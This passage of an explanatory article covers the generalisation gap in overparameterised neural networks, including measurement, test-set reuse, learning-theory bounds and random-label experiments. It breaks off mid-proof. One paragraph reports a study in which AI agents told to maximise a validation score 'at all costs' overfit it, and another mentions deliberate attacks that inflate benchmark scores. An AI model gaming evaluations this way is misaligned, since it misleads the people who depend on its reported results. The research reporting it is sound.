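# The generalisation gap in overparameterised neural networks: measurements and explanations

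## What the generalisation gap is and how it is measured

The generalisation gap is the difference between how well a trained neural network does on the examples used to train it and how well it does on new examples from the same source. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and passes the result on. A network for classifying images takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. Training means choosing the parameters using examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs.

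Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples. These networks often do quite well on new data, even though they can usually memorise every training answer and so might be expected to do badly. Theorists have spent more than a decade trying to explain this.

### Loss, risk and the gap

Training adjusts the parameters of a network $f$ to reduce a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, which compares the network's output for an input $x$ with the right answer $y$ and is small when the two agree. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Training normally uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, because it changes smoothly with the parameters, unlike the error rate.

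The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give its basic rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $B$ for a mini-batch (a small random set of training examples), and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch fastest. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training often takes many epochs.

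Suppose that all examples, old and new, come from one probability distribution $D$. The population risk of a network is its expected loss over that distribution, and its training loss is its average loss over the $n$ examples in the training set:

$$L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_{\text{train}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The generalisation gap is $L_D(f) - L_{\text{train}}(f)$. Practitioners cannot compute the first term because they do not have the whole distribution, so they estimate it with the test loss. This is the average loss on a test set, a collection of examples from the same source that plays no part in training. The estimate is unbiased because the parameters are fixed before anyone runs the network on the test examples. The training loss is a biased estimate because training chooses the parameters to make it low.

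The population risk has other ingredients besides the gap. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split it into three terms:

- irreducible error, the loss that remains even for someone who knows the true process behind the data, because part of the answer is random (the next word of a sentence, for instance);
- the approximation gap, which is the training loss minus the irreducible error;
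- the generalisation gap.

In large language models the generalisation gap tends to be very small compared with the irreducible error and the approximation gap. But if a network fits every training example exactly and some of the training labels are wrong at random, its training loss of zero is below the irreducible error, so the approximation gap is negative. The three terms add up to the test loss, which cannot be lower than the irreducible error, so the generalisation gap must be at least as large as the irreducible error.

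### A worked example

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. This standard dataset has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network has 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each training image. In one run, the team switched off two common aids: data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or recoloured copies of the training images, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. The network classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Its training error was therefore 0% and its test error 14.25%, a gap of 14.25 percentage points.

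The sampling error in this gap comes entirely from the test accuracy, because the training accuracy is an exact count over the examples that the definition refers to. The network classifies each independently drawn test image correctly with probability $p$, its unknown accuracy over the whole distribution. The fraction correct among $m$ such images therefore has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. With $p \approx 0.8575$ and $m = 10{,}000$, this is 0.0035, or 0.35 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations either way, which gives a gap of 14.25 ± 0.7 points.

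*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports an exact 95% interval that agrees with this estimate, 84.9% to 86.3% for a classifier that scored 85.6% on the same test set. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many images. The interval accounts only for the random choice of test images. A second training run from different random starting weights would produce another network with its own gap.

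Inception's gap of 14 points means that it mislabels one test image in seven, which is large in absolute terms but small compared with the gap the same network can produce. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones, the network still fitted all of them but scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten categories would achieve, for a gap of roughly 90 points. The number of parameters does not determine the size of the gap. A simpler network from the same experiments, with three fully connected layers of 512 units and 1,735,178 parameters, also reached 100% on the true training labels but only 52.39% on the test set. Its gap of 47.61 points is more than three times Inception's.

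### Why the gap is not a measure of quality

A program that answers "frog" to every picture is right about 10% of the time on both the training and test sets, so its gap is close to zero even though it is useless. Users care about the population risk, which is the sum of the training loss and the gap, so a low gap is good only when the training loss is low too. Comparing gaps makes most sense among networks with the same training error. When that error is zero, as in the runs above, the gap in error rate equals the test error.

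A statement about the gap is also incomplete unless it names the loss, because error rate and cross-entropy can move in opposite directions. An error rate cannot exceed 1, but cross-entropy (the negative log-likelihood) can be arbitrarily large, as Finzi and colleagues note, since a single confident mistake can add any amount to it. Suppose that a network tested on 100 images gives probability 0.9 to the right label on 90 of them and 0.1 on the 10 that it gets wrong. Its average cross-entropy is 0.33. After further training, it gives 0.999 to the right label on 92 images and 0.001 on the other 8. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 8%, but the cross-entropy has risen to 0.55. The extra training would therefore look helpful on a plot of error rate and like overfitting on a plot of cross-entropy.

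### Training loss that is not the training loss

The way software reports training loss can distort the estimated gap. Many training programs report the average of the mini-batch losses over an epoch. Because the parameters change after every mini-batch, this average covers many successive networks, most of them worse than the last, while the test loss is measured only on the last one. Early in training, when the loss falls quickly, the reported training loss can exceed the test loss, which makes the estimated gap negative.

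Augmentation has a similar effect, because a cropped or recoloured picture is usually harder to classify than the original. Dropout does too, by blanking out a random share of a layer's outputs at each training step. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss that SGD minimises, and if the program includes this penalty in the printed loss, the training loss contains a term that the test loss lacks. These effects are easy to remove by freezing the parameters, turning off dropout and augmentation, leaving out the penalty, and running the same evaluation code on the original training images and the test images.

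### Reusing the test set

People, not gradient descent, choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the length of training and the number of layers. The textbook procedure is to choose them by the score on a third dataset, the validation set, and to use the test set once at the end. Practitioners don't always follow it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) cite the official example code of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and the language model RoBERTa as cases where the same data served for selection and for the reported score. This kind of selection makes the test loss lower than the population risk. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call the difference, $L_D(f) - L_{\text{test}}(f)$, the adaptivity gap.

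In principle it could be large. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, start from a standard guarantee for losses between 0 and 1. If a procedure can end only in one of $M$ models, and the list of models is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out set of $m$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model on the list satisfies

$$|L_{\text{test}} - L_D| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2m}}$$

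With 10,000 test images and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 1.4 points for a single model and 2.3 points for a thousand models chosen in advance. But researchers look at one model's score before designing the next. Even if they learned only whether each model was "better" or "not better", a thousand looks would allow $2^{1000}$ different histories, each of which might lead to a different model, and the bound would grow to about 19 points. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, observed that much of the classical theory does not hold when a test set is used sequentially and adaptively. They proposed a leaderboard that updates its best score only when a submission beats the previous best, which reduces the number of possible histories.

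Measured adaptivity gaps are far smaller than that worst case. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition, but their final ranking depends on their private scores. The difference between the two scores estimates the adaptivity gap. Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically under 1 point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had tiny test sets or splits that were not truly random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

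Fregonara and colleagues measured how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, drew 30 random hyperparameter settings for each run, and compared the setting that scored best on a validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, less than the spread of 0.21 to 0.29 points between repeated runs, and the ranking of the eight architectures did not change. The inflation was larger on small language tasks, up to 2.8 points. Random search chooses each setting without regard to earlier scores, so a person or program that learns from every result might inflate scores more.

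Bertran and colleagues tested something closer to that. They let AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude run research loops on eight datasets, with repeated feedback from a validation set. With one-bit feedback on the five classification tasks, validation and fresh held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. They attribute this small gap to successful recipes being short. Given a summary of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), a fresh agent with no access to the validation data came within 5% of the original result or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints. There are few possible short recipes, so $M$ in the formula is small. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

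Overfitting from test-set reuse is mild when people and agents behave as they ordinarily do, but it may not stay mild when they have an incentive to cheat. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution. When a benchmark reports a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When the number of criteria grows at least in proportion to that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks opened a 90th-percentile gap in leaderboard scores that averaged 4.14 points with a single score as feedback and 8.36 points with richer feedback. Ordinary reuse is a minor correction for an image classifier with a gap of 14 points, but it could decide the order of a commercial leaderboard where the leading models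 are a point apart.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built new test sets as a stricter check on the effects of a decade of test-set reuse. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the originals came from. For ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the original images and paid crowd workers to check the labels using nearly the original instructions. They then ran existing models, unchanged, on both the old and new sets.

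| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
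| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. Three things could cause such a drop: adaptivity (years of tuning models on the old test set), a difference between the old distribution $D$ and the new one $D'$, and sampling error. Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about 1 point, too small to explain the drop. If later models had scored higher because of adaptivity, their advantage should have shrunk on the new images. It grew instead, with each point gained on the old set corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They conceded that adaptivity could still have lowered every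 model's accuracy by a roughly equal amount, which this comparison would not detect.

Two more ImageNet test sets built from the same pool showed how sensitive accuracy is to the choice of images. The result depended on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that a picture showed its category. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points when the pictures matched the original distribution of selection frequency, but rose by 2.1 points when the pictures with the highest agreement were chosen, so the filtering rule alone made a difference of about 14 points.

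Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to that matching step. About ten workers judged each image, so the measured share was noisy. The Flickr pool held more doubtful images than ImageNet did, so a Flickr image with a measured share of 0.75 was more likely than an ImageNet image with the same share to be a mediocre one that had scored high by chance. Matching on the measured share therefore let harder images into the new test set. With 40 new judgements per image, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements. After a statistical correction, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction also lowered the slope between old and new accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, which removes the evidence that better models improved more on the new images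 than on the old ones. However, a slope near 1 still shows no sign of the shrinking returns that heavy test-set tuning would cause.

Labels may account for some of the remaining drop. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) re-scored 315 models because many photographs show several objects while the benchmark accepts only one answer. The drop ranged from about 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring, from 0 to 11 when any valid label counted as correct, and from 0 to 6 when models were scored on the whole set of valid labels. They attribute this reduction to a higher share of pictures with several valid labels in the new set, about 48% against 16% in the original. But those two shares come from separate labelling projects, and an earlier check of 1,000 images from each set put them at 34.4% and 30.0%, so the size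 of the label effect is less certain than the ranges suggest.

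## Before 2014: guarantees for every function a network can compute

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, offered an explanation of the gap long before networks grew large. Theorists fix a class of functions, such as every function a given network can compute with some setting of its weights. They then prove that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, training loss and population risk are close for all functions in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. The guarantee covers whichever function training produces, so proving it requires no knowledge of how SGD behaves. Losses in this section are error rates unless stated otherwise.

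### From one function to many

Suppose that somebody picks a classifier $f$ before seeing any data and then counts its mistakes on $n$ training examples. Each example is an independent trial that $f$ fails with probability $L_D(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such trials can stray from its expected value:

$$P\big(|L_{\text{train}}(f)-L_D(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

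With 50,000 examples, the chance of a gap above 1 point is less than 1 in 10,000.

A trained network does not meet the condition. Sutherland (2025) explains in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* that the choice of function depends on the whole training set, so its losses on those examples are no longer independent. In an extreme case, a lookup table stores the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their labels and answers "frog" to everything else. Its training error is 0 and its population error is about 90%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a gap this large would be almost impossible for a function chosen in advance. Similarly, a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, but if 1,000 people each toss one ten times, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is 62%.

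The remedy is to pay for every function that training might have chosen. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. If the class contains $M$ functions, the probability that any of them has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $f$ in the class,

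$$|L_D(f)-L_{\text{train}}(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The same formula bounds the error from reusing a test set, but here the training set replaces the test set. It depends on $M$ only through $\ln M$, so doubling the number of functions in the class adds about 0.69 to the numerator.

### Counting parameters

Every network on a computer belongs to a finite class, because its weights occupy a finite number of bits. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 1,649,402 parameters. At 32 bits each, they occupy 52.8 million bits, so $M=2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ and $\ln M$ is about 36.6 million. Dividing $\ln M$ by $2n=100{,}000$ and taking the square root gives 19.1. The bound therefore guarantees only that the error rate on new images exceeds the training error by no more than about 19, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is called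 vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

For the formula to bound the gap by one half, $\ln M$ must be about 25,000, which allows 36,000 bits (4.5 kilobytes) for the entire network, or 0.02 bits per parameter. Matching Inception's actual 14-point gap would allow only about 2,900 bits. With all 32 bits per parameter, a bound of one half would require 73 million training images. Sutherland does a similar calculation for a 100-megabyte network and finds that it would need about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with probability one half, an error within 20 points of the best network in the class. A fraction of a bit per parameter is possible if the trained network has a much shorter description than its list of weights, and work on compression has pursued this idea since 2017.

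Part of the excess comes from the union bound. Sutherland notes that the bound treats two networks as separate risks even if they differ by only 0.00001 in a single parameter and make nearly the same mistakes.

### VC dimension

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this redundancy by counting the different ways a class of functions can label a set of points, so two functions that label the points identically count as one. A class shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible labelling of them with two labels, and its VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can shatter three points that are not all on one line, producing all eight labellings, but cannot shatter any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

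Once $n$ exceeds $d$, the number of labellings that the class can produce on $n$ points is at most $(en/d)^d$, which grows far more slowly than $2^n$. The proof compares the training set with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so that only labellings of $2n$ points matter, and then applies a union bound over those. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, gives the result in this form: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ in the class,

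$$L_D(f)\le L_{\text{train}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2en/d)+8\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

The theorem applies to infinite classes and to any distribution of data. Its converse also holds, so a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its capacity is finite (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*).

For networks, however, it again amounts to counting parameters. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks of threshold units, which output +1 or −1. With $W$ weights and $N$ units, the VC dimension is at most $2W\log_2(eN)$, and for large networks with one hidden layer it is at least roughly $W$. They concluded that a network needs about $W/\varepsilon$ examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 90% accuracy, that means ten examples per weight, which was already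 a rule of thumb and which they thought worked fairly well in practice. By this rule Inception would need 16.5 million images, 330 times as many as it had.

They also proved that any learning algorithm will fail on some distributions if it has too few examples, where the threshold is again of order $W/\varepsilon$. This worst-case result leaves open whether photographs of frogs and lorries resemble those distributions.

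The number of parameters does not exactly determine VC dimension either. A network with a single hidden unit that computes a sine has infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can fit any labels (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023, *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*). However, VC dimension never exceeds $\log_2 M$, so limiting the number of bits always limits it.

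The constants in Neal's formula also matter. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty falls below one half only if the VC dimension $d$ is under about 220. A linear classifier that separates two classes of CIFAR-10 images has a VC dimension of 3,073, one more than the number of colour values in an image. Its penalty is 1.5, so the bound is vacuous even for this model, which is not overparameterised.

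### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension takes no account of the data. Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the inputs at hand, by testing how well the class can fit noise. Give each input $x_i$ a random label $\sigma_i$, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the class $F$ that agrees best with those labels:

$$\hat{R}(F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\max_{f\in F}\ \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

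For classifiers with outputs ±1, the quantity in brackets is 1 minus twice the lowest error rate on the random labels. A class that can do no better than 40% errors on noise has complexity 0.2, and a class that can fit any labels has complexity 1. Writing $R(F)$ for the average of $\hat{R}(F)$ over training sets, the corresponding theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ in the class:

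$$L_D(f)\le L_{\text{train}}(f)+R(F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, showed that this guarantee is never much worse than the VC bound and can be considerably better. They also proved that a single sample with a single set of random labels gives a reliable estimate of the complexity. Computing this estimate is difficult because it requires finding the function in the whole class that best fits the random labels. If a class can fit every labelling of its training inputs, the bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous.

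### The U-shaped curve

Both theorems bound the population risk by a training error plus a penalty. As the class grows, the lowest training error falls, because there are more functions to choose from, while the penalty rises. Their sum typically falls and then rises. Vapnik based structural risk minimisation on this. The method orders classes by capacity and picks the function with the smallest sum. Textbooks showed the test error itself following the same U-shaped curve, where small models underfit, large models overfit, and the best model lies at the bottom.

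A second argument for the U came from statistics. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, split the expected squared error of a prediction into parts. If $f_S$ is the function learned from training set $S$, and $f^*(x)$ is the average correct answer for input $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_S(x)-y)^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_S[f_S(x)]-f^*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(f_S(x)-\mathbb{E}_S[f_S(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\text{noise}$$

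Bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance measures how much predictions change from one training set to another. Geman and colleagues argued that a flexible model has low bias but high variance. They tested this on noisy images of handwritten digits, training each method on many separate training sets and measuring its error on 600 other digits. For nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the labels of the $k$ most similar training examples, the error followed a clear U-shaped curve as $k$ varied.

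Geman and colleagues found that variance dipped in their widest neural networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. They still maintained that variance rises with the number of hidden units, and attributed the dip to unconverged training and early stopping. Neal, who lists seven textbooks that teach the bias-variance trade-off, argues that these measurements never supported it for neural networks.

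The theory also gave weaker support for the U-shaped test-error curve than drawings of it suggested. An upper bound on test error can rise without the error itself rising. In linear regression, variance does grow in proportion to the number of parameters, but the proof requires inverting a matrix that is not invertible once parameters outnumber examples. The classical result therefore does not apply to overparameterised models, where later work on double descent found that test error can fall a second time.

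A textbook by Abu-Mostafa and colleagues, quoted by Neal, defended using the VC bound to rank models because it is about equally loose for all of them. Zhang and colleagues' Inception and fully connected network are a counterexample, since they are nearly equal in size but have very different generalisation gaps. VC bounds for networks of this type also grow with depth, so the deeper Inception would get the larger bound despite its smaller gap.

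### The size of the weights

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, offered an alternative to counting parameters. The analysis uses the real number that a network outputs before it is converted to a label. If the sign gives the label, an output of 3 is more decisive than 0.01. The margin is the size of a correct output, and a good network should classify most training examples with a margin of at least some $\gamma$.

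The matching measure of capacity is the fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every labelling with outputs at least $\gamma$ above or below some reference value for each point. Variations in the output smaller than $\gamma$ therefore don't increase the capacity. With high probability, the population error is at most the share of training examples that the network misclassifies or classifies with a margin below $\gamma$, plus a term that grows with this dimension.

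Bartlett's shorter conference version bounds the dimension for networks of sigmoid units, which squash their input into a fixed range. Let $A$ be the largest total of absolute weights entering any unit, $B$ the largest input value, $\ell$ the number of layers and $k$ the number of inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, the dimension is at most

$$\frac{B^2(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)}}{\gamma^{2\ell}}\log k$$

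for some constant $c$. The number of units does not appear, so a network can be as wide as one likes if its weights stay small. When they are small, each sigmoid works in the nearly straight part of its curve and the network behaves much like a linear function. Bartlett took this as support for weight decay and for early stopping (ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum), since both tend to keep weights small.

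The result was still far from useful as a numerical guarantee. Doubling $A$ multiplies the bound on the dimension by 64 in a two-layer network and by about a billion in a five-layer one. With 50,000 examples, the extra term in the conference version's theorem drops below one half only when the dimension is 18 or less. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result also does not cover networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their output is unbounded. The lasting contribution was the idea that a huge network may have a small effective capacity.

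### Stability

Uniform convergence bounds also don't depend on how the algorithm searches the class. The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule has infinite VC dimension, yet removing one of its $n$ training examples changes its prediction for a new input with probability at most $k/n$. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) built a general theory on this kind of insensitivity. An algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if deleting any one example from any training set changes the loss of the learned function by at most $\beta$ at every possible input and label.

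The link to the gap takes two steps. Population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example that training did not use, while training loss is, on average, the loss on that same example after swapping it into the training set. The two learned functions differ by one swap, which is a deletion followed by an addition, so the expected gap is at most $2\beta$. Next, swapping one example can change the gap itself only slightly, and a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent examples stays near its average. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

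$$L_D\le L_{\text{train}}+2\beta+(4n\beta+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound is useful when $\beta$ shrinks like $1/n$. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that it does for support vector machines, linear classifiers on a possibly infinite set of features, trained with a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared size of the weights. If the inputs have length at most 1, then $\beta\le 1/(2\lambda n)$, however many features there are. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ keeps the gap below 0.12, while $\lambda=0.01$ gives a vacuous 1.1. (Here the training loss also counts correct answers with too small a margin.)

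Bousquet and Elisseeff state that a stable algorithm has to make a significant number of training mistakes, and that their method does not suit algorithms that simply minimise training error. Their method therefore does not cover networks that fit every training example exactly.

### Advice about large networks

Practitioners generally concluded that a network with more weights than examples was likely to generalise poorly. They could choose a smaller network or delete weights and units, which Baum and Haussler's analysis supported, since the sample size it requires depends mainly on the number of remaining weights. They could also keep a larger network and use weight decay or early stopping. Geman and colleagues found that even a network with four hidden units did best on new digits after about 100 training iterations, then got worse on them while its fit to the training set kept improving.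 Practitioners usually looked for the lowest point of the U-shaped test-error curve with cross-validation, which scores each candidate on examples left out of its training.

Geman and colleagues judged the feedforward networks of the day largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception, regardless of hardware, because learning without strong built-in assumptions would need prohibitively large training sets. But in 1996 Bartlett wrote that networks often performed well with far fewer training examples than weights, and gave this as his reason for seeking a better measure than the number of weights.

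## 2014 to 2017: networks that fit random labels

According to the textbook U-shaped curve, once a network is large enough to fit its training set exactly, making it larger should worsen its performance on new data, because extra units can only add capacity. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) tested this in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, using networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the images shrunk to 100 pixels. They used SGD until the training loss reached zero, without weight decay, dropout or early stopping.

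On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit all 50,000 training digits. Each unit has 110 weights (100 from the pixels and 10 to the outputs), so this network had 3,520 weights. Test error kept falling as the networks grew wider, and it did not rise even beyond 455 units, where the weights outnumber the training examples.

The team tested whether wider networks did better because they could represent the right answers more accurately, which might outweigh the harm from their extra capacity. They trained a tiny network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label that disagreed with its output. A network of that size could then represent the labels perfectly, so adding units could not improve the representation. Test error still fell with width, even when the team randomly changed 5% of the new labels, which should have given a large network noise to overfit.

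Adding weight decay reduced test error only slightly, and replacing SGD with a method that uses the whole training set at each step gave almost identical results. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that something other than network size was limiting capacity, and suggested that training implicitly favours solutions with small weights. They did not identify which measure of complexity this was.

Their results were still compatible with the classical theory. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define the effective capacity of a training procedure $A$ as the set of functions that it can produce from some dataset $D$:

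$$\mathrm{EC}(A)=\{h : h\in A(D)\ \text{for some } D\}$$

If SGD could reach only a small, simple set of functions, uniform convergence over that set would explain the small gap, however many parameters the network had.

### Replacing the labels

Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility by training networks on data with nothing to learn. They compared the original images and labels with five corrupted versions:

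- partially corrupted labels, where each image has a probability $p$ of receiving a random class in place of its label;
- random labels, where every image receives a random class;
- shuffled pixels, where one random rearrangement of the pixels applies to every training and test image;
- random pixels, where each image has its own rearrangement;
- Gaussian noise, where random values with the same mean and variance as the real images replace the pixels.

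Each random label stays the same throughout training, so the same dog might be labelled "aeroplane" in every epoch. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate and other hyperparameters as for the true labels. The small Inception network fitted every version of the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly.

Training took longer on random labels than on the true ones, but only by a small constant factor, between 1.5 and 3.5 according to the forum post *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. With random labels, the loss was slow to start falling but then fell quickly. It started to fall sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier for the network to fit arbitrary labels to them.

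The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The middle columns give test accuracy after training on the true labels, where every network reached at least 99.8% training accuracy. The runs with random labels used neither cropping nor weight decay. One version of Inception lacks batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs within each mini-batch.

| Network | Parameters | Random crops and weight decay | Random crops only | Weight decay only | Neither | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
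|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

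The result was similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A full-sized Inception network fit 95.20% of the random training labels without any retuning. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted CIFAR-10 labels from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, and their test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. When each label was replaced by a random class with probability $p=0.5$, about 55% of the labels were still correct, because a random class is right one time in ten. The networks learned from the remaining correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

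### Explicit regularisation

Textbooks advised using explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, to discourage complicated solutions in large networks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

The evidence that explicit regularisation is insufficient to control generalisation error comes from experiments with random labels. With the usual weight decay, Inception and the larger fully connected network still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, although AlexNet failed to converge. After longer training, Inception also fitted over 99% of them when the images were randomly cropped, and when they were randomly flipped and rotated. On ImageNet, it fitted 91.18% of the random labels even with both dropout and weight decay.

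The evidence that regularisation is unnecessary for generalisation is strongest on CIFAR-10. Random crops raised Inception's test accuracy by about 3 points and weight decay changed it by less than half a point, while replacing a three-layer fully connected network with Inception raised it by 33 points. On ImageNet, however, switching off augmentation, dropout and weight decay cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80% and widened the generalisation gap from about 14 points to 40. Restoring augmentation alone brought test accuracy back to 72.95%. Zhang and colleagues stress that 59.80% is still far above chance. The 40-point gap is also far smaller than the same network's 95-point gap on random labels.

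### A small network that can fit anything

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels does not take a large network. For any $n$ distinct points with $d$ coordinates each, there is a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights that outputs any chosen values on those points:

$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\max\{\langle a,x\rangle-b_j,\,0\}$$

The vector $a$ has $d$ entries, and the thresholds $b_j$ and output weights $w_j$ account for $n$ each. The proof has three steps:

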